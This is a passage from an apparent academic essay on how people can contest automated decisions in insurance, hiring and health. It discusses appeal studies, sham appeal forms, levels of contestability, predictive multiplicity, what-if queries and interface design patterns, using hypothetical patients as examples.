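Findings about human involvement vary more. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to holidaymakers, then surveyed 223 others about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, software sent warning letters by itself, while in the other it flagged properties for a civil servant, who decided whether to send a letter. Respondents rated software with a civil servant higher for ability, integrity and benevolence than software alone, and thought the process fairer. But even with the civil servant,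 the average benevolence rating was −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3.

Only the civil servant made a difference, perhaps because the civil servant made the decision, while the bank employee checked the software's uncertain cases. Neither experiment compared different kinds of human reviewer, so they offer little guidance on who should hear Ruth's appeal. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, draw on older work suggesting that people consider an appeal less fair if the original decision maker hears it.

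### Whether job seekers want appeals only to correct mistakes

People might like appeals only because appeals correct mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, which safeguards applicants had, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

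An appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would help 5 of every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 10% of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30%. Someone who wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes should want it about three times as much in the worse system.

The job seekers wanted it about equally in both. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 percentage points as negligible, and the change for appeals was within 3 points of zero. The value of opting out and of a bias audit also stayed roughly constant. These were the average effects across all the choices:

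| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI | 28.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among the applicants AI lets through | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
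| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The steady value of appeals fits the idea that people want a say partly for its own sake, but it also fits other explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that job seekers may have doubted that an appeal would work at a company that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the true error rate was lower. Appeals in the experiment also took no time or effort, unlike real ones.

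Perhaps many job seekers counted the attractive features without working out how they would combine. A human who sees every application, rather than only those the software lets through, can accept someone the software would have rejected. That advantage should matter more as wrongful rejections increase. Yet job seekers preferred this arrangement by only 3 points, and the preference did not grow with the error rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do not value appeals strictly by the mistakes they would correct, but much weaker evidence that they want respect instead.

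### An appeal form that changes nothing

If people value having a say for its own sake, institutions can gain by pretending to offer one. Ruth's insurer could put an appeal form on its website, thank each customer who used it, and automatically reject every appeal after two weeks. Some customers would probably think better of the insurer for offering the form, and if they value the opportunity to speak, most of them would not need to fill it in.

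In the economic experiment *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision makers* (2013), people who could state their opinion before a decision treated the authority more kindly afterwards, whatever it had decided. The paper presents this as a benefit for organisations, courts and politics. But an insurer that keeps refusing sound claims could benefit in the same way, especially if its customers would otherwise call a lawyer.

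Taking part can also lead people to blame themselves. When Lee and colleagues showed participants how their entries had produced the division of snacks, 12 of them attributed unsatisfactory results to people's entries rather than to the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". Ruth might conclude that she lost because she wrote a poor letter, even though nobody had read it.

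The surveys and experiments about insurance claims, loans and hiring could not have exposed such a form. Participants read that an appeal was available and who would hear it, but they could not check this and did not learn how often appeals succeeded. An insurer that promised a review but never read the letters would have received the same rating as one that made the same promise and read them.

Lyons and colleagues describe a study of social media users who were dissatisfied with the process for appealing against moderation decisions. The users complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no access to a human. A sham appeal form that produced prompt, polite refusals could fool customers for much longer than a process with these faults. Most of Ruth's fellow customers will appeal once at most, and they have no easy way to compare their replies.

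A stronger response to the objection is that a sham provides only the feeling of voice, not its non-instrumental value. The students who spoke after the researchers had set their target could know that they were too late to change it. Ruth's insurer could likewise tell her that its decision was final but that it wanted to hear about her experience before it reviewed the 20-session limit. That would be an honest way to give her voice without outcome control. With the automatic form, the insurer leads her to believe that someone will consider her reasons when nobody will. She may feel respected, but the insurer has treated her as a nuisance to be managed.

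Fairness ratings are therefore a poor target for institutions. They are useful evidence if people know how the procedure works, but an insurer that tests several versions of its appeal form and keeps the one customers rate highest may end up choosing the most soothing wording without changing its decisions.

### What an insurer would have to publish

Ruth's voice in an appeal is real if her reasons can affect the result. Over many appeals, this means that the insurer is more likely to reverse a refusal when it was wrong than when it was right:

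P(reversed | refusal was wrong) > P(reversed | refusal was right)

Automatic rejection fails this test because both probabilities are zero. Giving in to one customer in five at random also fails. Giving in to whoever complains most loudly would satisfy some customers, but it would usually fail too.

The share of appeals that customers win cannot show whether an insurer passes. Suppose three insurers each receive 1,000 appeals. Independent clinicians recheck the files and conclude that 300 of each insurer's refusals were wrong and 700 were right.

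| | Weighs each appeal | Gives in at random | Rejects almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed | 180 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| Right refusals reversed | 20 of 700 | 140 of 700 | 7 of 700 |
| Success rate | 20% | 20% | 1% |

On these invented figures, the insurer that weighs appeals and the one that gives in at random would publish the same success rate. A low rate does not prove that appeals are a sham either. If only 10 of the 1,000 refusals had been wrong, an insurer that reversed exactly those 10 would have decided every appeal correctly, with a success rate of 1%.

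To show that its appeals are real, an insurer would have to let outside clinicians recheck a random sample of them. It would also have to publish how often it had reversed the refusals those clinicians thought wrong, and how often it had reversed the ones they thought right. Clinicians will disagree about some cases, so the figures would be approximate, but they should be enough to tell the three insurers apart.

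The sample should also include refusals that nobody appealed. In Martin and Waldman's insurance example, the software decided which claims to pay by predicting how likely the policyholder was to contest a refusal. A real insurer that did this could handle every appeal impeccably while refusing claims from the people least likely to complain.

It would also help if the insurer published simpler facts: how long reviewers spend on a file, whether they can reverse a refusal themselves, and which rules it has changed because of appeals. If dozens of people recovering from operations win appeals against the 20-session limit and the insurer keeps applying it to everyone else, it is paying for extra sessions just to quiet the people who complain.

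Ruth could not learn from any of this whether anyone had read her own letter, but she can check whether the reply deals with what she wrote. If she explained that her second operation had set back her recovery and the reply does not mention it, she has good reason to be suspicious. A reply that does mention it is only weak reassurance, because software can write a sympathetic letter that repeats her points. She should look for a reason why the operation did not change the decision, because she could then dispute that reason.

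### From loans and job applications to health

None of these experiments on algorithms involved patients contesting judgements about their own health. The closest example is the insurance claim in Martin and Waldman's surveys, but Martin and Waldman did not specify health insurance. Much of the older research on voice comes from Western countries, usually the United States, and people elsewhere may be less bothered by having no say.

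The findings apply best to Ruth's insurer, which, like a lender or an employer, uses general rules to decide who gets something they want. An appeal would probably make its refusals seem fairer to patients too, but there is little reason to expect an effect of the same size. It is easier to approve of an appeal on Kim's behalf than to write one between panic attacks. Job seekers can also apply elsewhere, while Ruth cannot easily change insurer in the middle of her treatment, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for people without alternatives.

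Feeling fairly treated is also different from getting care. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, cite evidence that the fairness of a result matters more to people's satisfaction with it, while the fairness of the procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution. A good hearing might therefore improve Ruth's view of her insurer without doing much to console her for losing her therapy. These studies measured opinions and choices, so they provide no evidence that a hearing would help her recover.

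The comparison with Ruth's clinic is less close. A loan applicant usually wants the money whether or not the bank has judged the risk correctly, but Ruth wants her doctor to be right about whether she has depression, because a mistake in either direction could harm her. She may therefore care more than the job seekers did about whether contesting corrects errors. Being heard may also matter more at the clinic, since she has to keep confiding in the same doctor. But a reassuring conversation could harm her if it left a wrong diagnosis in place and persuaded her not to seek a second opinion.

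The findings apply least to Ruth's watch. The students in 1990 gave their opinions to people, whereas a thumbs-down button under a stress score may send hers to a database that nobody reads. That probably wouldn't make her feel that she counts. There is also little reason to ask for her opinion without letting her change the score, since she knows best whether she felt stressed. If the watch still displays "high stress" after she presses the button, the company has ignored the best evidence it could get.

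## What evidence should overturn an automated judgement

An insurer that reads every appeal honestly still has to decide which reasons justify changing a result. Freiesleben and colleagues propose holding decision makers to their own standards. If a clinic flags everyone whose risk exceeds a certain level, and evidence shows that a patient's risk is below that level, the clinic should withdraw the flag. This approach is practical because few disputes reach a court, and a patient can more easily persuade a clinic that it has broken its own rule than that the rule is wrong. It doesn't cover objections to the rule itself, such as an objection to the insurer's limit of 20 sessions.

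A hypothetical clinic uses software that combines health records with sleep data from patients' watches. The software flags anyone whose estimated chance of depression is above 0.30. Three patients, Hana, Marcus and Joan, think their flags are wrong, each for a different reason.

### Three versions of one decision

If the clinic knew everything, it would flag exactly the patients who have depression. Let y be 1 for a patient who has it and 0 for one who does not. Freiesleben and colleagues call the ideal decision, d*, normatively correct:

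d* = y

"Normatively" refers to the aim that the decision maker has adopted, which need not be a good one.

The software cannot observe y, so the clinic has to judge by a patient's features, x. The epistemically correct decision, d, is the one that those features justify under the rule described earlier, which compares the true probability of depression, p(x), with the threshold, τ:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

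The actual decision, d̂, uses the model's estimate, p̂, in place of p, and the recorded features, x̃, in place of x:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Whether a flag is justified is a separate question from whether the patient has depression. If 100 patients each have a true probability of depression of 0.40, given their features, the threshold justifies flagging them all, even though about 60 of them do not have it. A recording error can also lead to an unjustified flag on someone who happens to be depressed.

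Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error that a person might be able to show, and errors at the top level give the strongest grounds for reversal.

| Level | What is wrong | Example at a threshold of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the person's condition | The clinic flags a patient who is not depressed |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true features justify | The clinic flags a patient whose true features give her a 22% chance |
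| Somewhere contestability | The decision would be wrong for someone with similar features | The clinic rightly flags her, but would wrongly pass over a patient who sleeps ten minutes longer |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate would be wrong for someone with similar features | The model puts a similar patient at 60% instead of 45%, and flags her either way |

Only the top two levels concern the decision about the patient herself. A patient who proves a claim at any other level has shown that the model has a fault, but its judgement about her may still be right.

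### What explanations of a model can prove

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would give people the evidence they need. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), for example, suggested that anyone who wants to contest a decision should be able to request a faithful explanation of the model, in addition to advice on getting a better result. The person could then compare the explanation with common sense.

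Freiesleben and colleagues examine three popular methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to someone's features that would have changed the decision. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's estimates for similar cases, to show whether each feature raises or lowers those estimates. Anchors looks for a short list of conditions that almost always produce the same decision in similar cases.

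A model trained on 1,000 German credit records turned down one applicant but would have accepted her if she had asked to borrow 1,382 instead of 1,344. This conflicts with two intuitions, that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision and that asking for more money should not help. LIME confirmed that a larger loan improved the model's estimate for her. But even if both intuitions are right, the rejection may have been correct, and the mistake may be that the model would have approved the larger loan.

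Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with a counterexample, which is easy to put in terms of depression. Suppose that a symptom score between 0 and 1 equals a patient's true chance of depression, and that the threshold is 0.5. A faulty model doubles any score below 0.5. (For higher scores, it subtracts the doubled score from 2.)

| | Patient | Slightly different patient |
|---|---|---|
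| Symptom score and true chance | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Actual decision | No flag | Flag |
| Epistemically correct decision | No flag | No flag |

The patient with a score of 0.20 hoped for a referral and learns that a score of 0.26 would have got her one. She objects that so small a difference should not matter. She is right, but neither score justifies a flag. The decision not to refer her is therefore correct, and the model's error was flagging the patient who scored 0.26.

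A conflict between an anchor and common sense also shows, at most, that some nearby decision is wrong. A conflict with LIME shows even less, because an estimate can be too high or too low without changing any decision. Common sense is also often mistaken. A lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and a patient who assumes that more sleep always lowers her depression estimate may not know that some people with depression sleep too much.

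Freiesleben and colleagues consider an error on a similar case a very weak signal, since most models make some such errors. Their proof rules out reversing a decision because of such an error alone. It does not cover complaints about discrimination, which they deliberately set aside. If an applicant would have got the job had only his race been different, he does not have to show that the model misjudged his ability. As Huang and Grote argue, the employer should not have let his race affect the decision at all.

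### A night when the watch was on a table

Hana's watch was on a table for much of one night and recorded 4 hours of sleep. The software treated this as her usual amount, gave her an estimate of 0.34, and flagged her. She had slept for 7 hours. Replacing 4 with 7 lowers the model's estimate to 0.22.

Wrong recorded data are the clearest reason for reversing a result. The argument is short:

1. The clinic accepts the model's decisions when the features are accurate.
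2. Hana's true features include 7 hours of sleep, and the record is wrong.
3. With her true features, the model does not flag her.
4. So, by the clinic's own standard, the flag is wrong.

The first step assumes that the model is right, which is a strong assumption for any model. But if the clinic rejects that assumption, it has no reason to trust the flag.

Hana has to learn what the software recorded, find out what the model estimates for 7 hours of sleep, and persuade the clinic that she slept that long. Persuading the clinic may be the hardest, because a gap in the watch's pulse readings would show that she wasn't wearing it, but not that she was asleep. But she may not need to prove the full 7 hours. If the estimate is 0.30 or lower for every sleep time above 5 hours, she only has to show that she slept for more than 5, and her own account of when she went to bed and got up may be enough.

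An error that doesn't change the decision is a reason to correct the record but not to withdraw the flag. If correcting Hana's sleep record had lowered the estimate only to 0.31, the flag would stand.

The choice of replacement figure can also matter when an estimate is close to the threshold. The model was trained on watch recordings, and some watches, like the Garmin device in the Antwerp study, tend to overestimate sleep. The fairest replacement for Hana's "4 hours" is therefore what her watch would have recorded on her wrist, which might be more than 7. The difference would not matter with an estimate of 0.22, but it could with one of 0.29.

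### When equally good models disagree

Marcus's records are accurate, and the clinic's model flags him. But the developers could easily have ended up with a different model, because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which random numbers to start from. Suppose they repeat the training 100 times, varying only these choices, and get 100 models that are equally accurate overall. Of these, 62 flag Marcus and 38 do not. Such disagreement is called predictive multiplicity.

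Given Marcus's features and the threshold, only one decision is epistemically correct. If it is to flag him, 38 of the models are wrong about him. If it is not to flag him, 62 are. Either way, at least 38 are wrong:

P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about Marcus) ≥ min(0.62, 0.38) = 0.38

This lower bound means that a clinic picking one of the 100 models at random would have at least a 38% chance of picking one that was wrong about Marcus. It does not mean that his flag has a 38% chance of being wrong, because the flag came from one of the 62 models that agree about him, and those are either all right or all wrong. The 38% is also not the chance that he is free of depression, since even someone who is well can be given a justified flag.

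The bound also assumes that his recorded features are correct and that the clinic has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others. The developers must choose the models without looking at his case, or they could pick a set that agreed with them. Even then, 0.38 is only an estimate of how the training process behaves, and another 100 models could easily give a figure several points higher or lower.

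Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity as evidence that can justify a reversal. That seems too strong in Marcus's case. The bound is the smaller of two shares that add up to 1, so it cannot exceed 0.5 and cannot show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right. If the clinic withdrew his flag, it would adopt the answer that most of its models reject. He would have a better case if the clinic's model flagged him and most of the others did not.

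The individual estimates would be more useful to his doctor than the vote. If they all lie between 0.28 and 0.32, the models agree about his risk and merely fall on different sides of the threshold, so his doctor should use the number and ignore the label. If they range from 0.05 to 0.70, the models have learned little about people like him, and his doctor needs other information.

How often equally valid models disagree varies widely. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in some random starting values. The models in one group disagreed about 1.2% of blood cell images, while those in another disagreed about 50% of breast ultrasounds. The 50% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an image counted as a disagreement if even one model's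 answer differed, and there were only 156 test images.

Agreement did not guarantee accuracy either, since whole groups of models gave the same wrong answer on some chest X-rays. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest automating only the cases on which several models agree and sending the rest to experts. In their tests, this generally made the automated predictions more accurate, but it would not help a patient for whom all the models gave the same wrong answer.

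*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of reoffending predictions, reports that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. It found that arbitrariness in predictions may be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest.

A more fundamental challenge comes from Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, who argue that nobody has to accept widespread disagreement between good models. Their procedure, which *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) also describes, uses the disagreement to improve them:

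1. Find a large group of people for whom one model's estimates are well above the other's.
2. Check how many people in the group really had the condition.
3. Adjust a model that was wrong, so that its average estimate for the group matches the true figure.
4. Repeat until the models agree about nearly everyone.

Suppose one model gives a group of 1,000 patients an average risk of 40%, another gives them 20%, and 22% turn out to have depression. The developers would lower the first model's estimates for that group by an average of 18 percentage points. Each adjustment makes a model more accurate, so the process cannot go on for long. The models end up agreeing, but their estimates may still be inaccurate.

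If different models give many patients estimates as scattered as Marcus's, from 0.05 to 0.70, the clinic cannot excuse its model by saying that others are just as good. It could build a better one, provided it has reliable data on who was depressed. Reconciling the models helps less for patients near the threshold. If two models put Marcus's risk at 0.29 and 0.31, their estimates are close, but only one model flags him.

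The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues suggest that an institution can treat these people differently because there are few of them, either by referring them to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction favours them. The second option works when an insurer is deciding whether to stop Marcus's therapy, but it is less helpful at the clinic, where it is not obvious whether a flag that might lead to treatment is good or bad for him.

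### A bereavement the model has no field for

Joan's records are also accurate, and all 100 models flag her. She has slept badly and rarely gone out since her husband died six weeks ago, but the software has no field for bereavement.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the decision. Let X be the features the model uses, and let E be the extra evidence, with values x and e for Joan. Her bereavement is overruling evidence if:

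d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e)

The flag can be epistemically correct given X but incorrect given X and E together, so Joan does not have to find any fault in the model. She appeals to the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed this principle in 1947.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the principle with a proof that the best possible model with extra features makes no more mistakes on average than the best possible model without them. But the proof counts every mistake equally, which suits a threshold of 0.5 and not the clinic's 0.30. Suppose 100 patients each have a 25% chance of depression, so the clinic flags none of them and misses 25 cases. Extra information divides them into 50 people with a 10% chance and 50 with a 40% chance. The clinic now flags the second group, so it misses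 only 5 cases but raises 30 false alarms, which increases the total number of mistakes from 25 to 35.

The extra information is still worth having if the clinic weighs its mistakes in the way its threshold implies. A threshold of 0.30 makes sense if a missed case is 7/3 times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harms are then equal at a risk of 0.30 (0.30 × 7/3 = 0.70 × 1). With that weighting, the harm falls from about 58 to 42, so the principle holds at the clinic's threshold.

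The effect of Joan's bereavement on her own probability of depression is less clear. Grief could explain her bad nights and her staying at home, but bereavement can also bring on depression. Her probability depends on how many recently bereaved people with her pattern are depressed, and the clinic has no model that estimates this. If her doctor talks to her, learns that she still enjoys her grandchildren's visits and has begun to sleep better, and concludes that her chance of depression is well below 0.30, that evidence is enough to overturn the flag.

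Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a model predicts that a vegan named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. This is probably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much. If the model is 95% accurate, he now has a reason to think he is among the 5% it gets wrong. That reason is weaker than it looks because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction may be right even if the explanation about dietary iron does not apply to him.

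Nobody can observe in advance whether a loan applicant will repay, so overruling evidence is often the closest anyone can get to proving a lending decision normatively incorrect. But a clinician can assess whether Joan has depression now. A careful assessment is much better evidence than the flag, so she and her doctor don't need to argue about the software.

### Reopening a case and reversing it

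Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to start a review. They call this the triggering standard and distinguish it from the overturning standard, the stricter requirement for reversing a decision. Because their standard is lower, they see more use in counterfactual explanations than Freiesleben and colleagues do.

| Evidence | Enough to start a review? | Enough to withdraw the flag? |
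|---|---|---|
| A trivial change would have removed a patient's flag | Perhaps, if the change clearly has nothing to do with depression | No |
| Hana says that her watch was on a table | Yes | Yes, once the clinic accepts that she slept long enough to bring the estimate down to 0.30 |
| 38 of 100 models do not flag Marcus | Yes | Not without other evidence |
| Joan says that her husband has died | Yes | Yes, if her doctor then puts her chance of depression at 0.30 or lower |

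A lower standard for starting a review makes sense because a review is a small burden compared with the harm a wrong decision can do. Hana's word should be enough for someone to look at her watch data, even if the clinic requires more evidence before it changes her record. Many sound challenges would fail if patients had to provide proof at the start, since the institution often holds the evidence they need.

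The case of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, shows that overturning a judgement can take much more evidence than getting it reviewed. If he learned that a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview, he would have good grounds for a review. To win, he would also have to show that his disorder had lowered his score and that it had little bearing on his ability to do the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that he worked well, but another applicant given the same explanation might have none.

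### What-if queries

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. Ruth's insurer might have kept paying if she had attended fewer sessions, or if she had been ten years younger. An insurer that wanted to avoid trouble would tell her only about the sessions. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking", and argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that explanations should aim at understanding instead. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes the same imbalance of power. Disclosing only a few factors protects trade secrets and makes a model harder to manipulate, but it leaves people dependent on whoever chooses the factors.

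Huang and Grote doubt that better understanding is enough. The main reason for a decision might be legal while a minor one is illegal, and someone contesting the decision needs to know about the minor one. They propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access and think European law may already support a right to it. Ruth could then enter a younger age and see whether the recommendation changed.

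*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving people 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to the version of the model that made it, with up to 50 queries. Standard tests for discrimination would take 10 to 15 of them. A person would have grounds for an appeal if a change that ought to be irrelevant moved the result across the threshold or moved their ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The institution would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse its decision.

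Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This doesn't establish that the model underrates her because, as with any counterfactual, the new score may be the mistaken one. It is much stronger evidence of age discrimination, although the employer might still have a legitimate explanation.

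Queries suit Hana's problem best, because she can enter 7 hours and see the estimate fall. They would not help Joan, because there is no field for a bereavement, and Marcus could not use them to learn about the other 99 models. The clinic's developers would have to train those models, which could take little computing for a simple model and a great deal for a complex one.

Another drawback of access is that people who learn what produces a flag can arrange to get or avoid one. Hana now knows that she can raise her estimate by leaving her watch on a table. This matters little at the clinic, where a doctor will talk to her anyway, but more at an insurer that uses the estimate to decide who gets therapy. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are better placed to exploit such knowledge. Stewart points out that American organisations have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 despite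 similar worries. Institutions can also cheat by making a model behave better during tests than in use, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

The answers can also reveal the model itself. A limit of 50 queries, which Stewart thinks would prevent this, would not protect a simple model. Suppose a model multiplies each of four features by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability by a standard formula. Anyone who knows its form can work out the four weights and the constant from five well-chosen queries, if the answers are exact. Rounding the answers would make this harder, but it could hide a small change that someone needed as evidence. Queries can also reveal private information about the people whose records were used to train the model. That is a good reason for a limit, though Huang and Grote recognise that fewer queries give people less chance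 of finding what they need.

The effort of contesting a judgement may be the greatest burden on patients. Huang and Grote compare it to explaining a headache to a doctor, when the patient knows her own life better than anyone but may not know which part of it matters. Like Vredenburgh, they would provide expert help, from case workers who know the model. Stewart would also have standard tests run automatically, so that a person only has to request them and read a report in plain language, though even that is a lot to ask of someone who may be depressed.

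People can often find an error more easily by checking the recorded data than by testing different inputs. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts is wrong. She could discover this by testing one figure after another, but the bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct. If the clinic had shown Hana the words "usual sleep: 4 hours", she could have corrected them without making any queries.

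## Design patterns for correcting and negotiating a result

Hana can correct "usual sleep: 4 hours" only if a screen shows her the record and lets her change it. In *Designing Contestability* (2017), an early attempt to design for such challenges, Hirsch and colleagues described an automated assessment and training tool for psychotherapists. It scored therapists' skills from recordings of counselling sessions. A wrong score could damage a therapist's livelihood, and the therapist might know things about the client that the recording did not reveal. Hirsch and colleagues concluded that people should be able to challenge software that evaluates their behaviour, and made this a design principle.

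Several design strategies came from a project on software that scores therapy sessions. Therapists should be able to trace a score back to the parts of the session behind it, see how confident the software is, and test how changing an input affects the score. They should also be able to ask questions, add missing context and record disagreement. Developers should collect feedback over several rounds and teach users where the tool tends to go wrong.

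*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) combined these strategies with others from a systematic review. Its framework has five features for the system and six practices for the people who build and run it. The features are built-in safeguards, such as sending a case to a person when a second model disagrees with the first; interactive control over decisions; explanations; human review on request; and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the whole system. The practices are to set limits before development starts, involve people with conflicting views in choosing data and models, check quality during development, check it again after release, train users to reduce the risk of misuse, and accept oversight by third parties.

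In their framework, Alfrink and colleagues intended interactive control mainly for the professionals who operate a system. But someone who wears a health-tracking watch both operates it and is the person it assesses, so designers can give her controls that a bank would give only to its staff. The framework organises other people's proposals and does not test them.

### What people want before they object

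In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would need to contest a decision. Each read an invented letter that accused them of an illegal holiday rental, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet about the software behind the accusation. The sheet listed how much each feature had added to their risk, such as 3.87 for the street and 2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

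All the participants wanted to know why the software had picked them out, but the list did not include the reason. "Don't give me these numbers," said one, who wanted a concrete reason. People who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they could not see how to use that information in an objection. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to examine how the developers had built the system. Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party to help them.

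For Ruth, "earlier depressive episode: +0.9" would be much less useful than "your record lists a depressive episode in 2019", which she can deny. Patients may want even less technical detail than the people in this study, who were all graduates. A few participants admitted that they read the information sheet only because the interview required it.

One participant suggested that the system should not flag someone again after a reviewer clears them. This rule makes more sense for a house with a valid rental licence than for depression. Ruth may be well in September and ill in January, so her clinic should prevent the same mistake from recurring without exempting her from all later flags.

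### Correcting the record and adding to it

Correcting an input is the most direct pattern. Hana replaces 4 hours of sleep with 7, and the software recalculates her estimate. This works for facts that someone can check, such as a date or a past diagnosis. It fails when the recorded fact is true but misleading, like Ruth's two weeks at home. People may also falsify facts, as the woman who altered her period dates did, if they have no other way to reject an output. A product that lets people edit inputs should therefore let them dispute the output separately, and should keep the original value where a doctor can see it.

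Joan has nothing to correct, so she needs a way to add context. She types that her husband died six weeks ago. The model has no field for bereavement, so her note cannot change the estimate, but the clinic can hold the flag until her doctor has read the note. Adding context suits facts the designers did not foresee, but it fails when nobody reads the note.

*Contestability on the Margins*, which concerns public services, suggests that algorithms could request more information when a case is close to the decision boundary. Joan's clinic could send a few questions to everyone with an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35 before flagging any of them. That would catch some mistakes with little effort, but a missing fact can matter just as much to someone with an estimate of 0.60, who would not be sent the questions.

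### Answering the label

Ruth could record her disagreement beside the clinic's flag, leaving the estimate unchanged. Her doctor would see "at risk of depression" next to her statement that a broken ankle has kept her at home and that she still enjoys seeing her family. Recording both views suits questions that neither the patient nor the software should settle alone, and it preserves both accounts for the next doctor. It fails if the doctor reads only the estimate or treats the disagreement as a symptom. A note that says only "Patient disputes this" is easy to dismiss, so it should include the facts she offers.

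For the stress score, a note would be too weak, because the screen would still show "high stress" as the official description of an evening she enjoyed. An override lets her replace the label with "happy", which the app then uses in its charts and weekly summaries. The heart measurement doesn't change. Overrides suit claims about present feelings but not claims about how much someone drank last week. Even for feelings, an override becomes unreliable if other people reward certain results. If an insurer gave discounts to calm customers, stressed customers would have a reason to override their scores too.

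### Testing the result

A what-if control lets Ruth change an input in a trial copy of her record and see the new result without changing her real record. Alfrink and colleagues note that this can work even if a company will not disclose its rules. The control suits someone who wants to find out which recorded fact affects the result, although the answer can more easily justify a review than prove the result wrong.

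What-if results are easy to mistake for advice. Suppose the mood app's prediction improves when Ruth changes "days at home" from 14 to 7. The prediction reflects a pattern in which people who go out more tend to report better moods. It isn't evidence that going out would improve her mood, and walking on her ankle could injure her. The screen should state this beside the result. It should also label the changed figure as a trial, so that a doctor who later reads her record doesn't mistake the invented outings for real ones.

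Another pattern is to display a range instead of one number. Marcus doesn't enter anything, but seeing the range may change what he decides to contest. If equally good models give him estimates from 0.05 to 0.70, showing him that range is more honest than telling him he is "at risk", and it gives him a reason to request a proper assessment. This pattern suits estimates that vary with arbitrary training choices or sensor noise.

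A narrow range can still be wrong. All 100 models flagged Joan, but none had information about her bereavement. The display should therefore label the range by what it covers, for example "how much our models differ" rather than "how sure we are about you". People may also focus on the frightening end of a range, particularly if they are already anxious.

### Asking for a person

A request for human review suits disputes that have serious consequences or involve facts that don't fit a standard form. Alfrink and colleagues point out that a reviewer is a poor safeguard if they have only the software's information or lack the authority to change its result. A reviewer at Ruth's clinic would need to see the original records and talk to her. Reviewers can also introduce their own biases, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing reviewers' performance with the automated procedure's.

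The review request should be on the same screen as the result, and it should carry over what Ruth has already entered. Otherwise she will have to explain her ankle problem to the app, then to a receptionist and then to the reviewer. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests asking people whether they want someone to contact them, instead of just giving them a phone number. This would help a patient who feels too low to call.

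Few trials have tested these patterns, and the closest ones, described earlier, were not about health. In those trials, people approved of appeals against loan rejections and of human review in hiring. In the experiment on dividing snacks, trying alternatives led some people to accept the original result, which is indirect evidence for what-if controls.

None of these experiments shows that the patterns make health judgements more accurate. Four patterns seem not to have had even this kind of trial in health products: correcting an input, recording disagreement, showing a range, and keeping a reduced service when someone withholds data. The lack of testing extends beyond health. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI included a study of whether people could understand the explanations.

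### How far a correction reaches

When Ruth replaces "high stress" with "happy", her correction can act at three depths.

| Depth | What changes | Ruth's evening at the play | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | The label for one occasion | The entry for that evening reads "happy" | A later calculation overwrites it |
| Her own model | How the software interprets her later data | Similar evenings produce fewer stress alerts | The software misses a real change in her |
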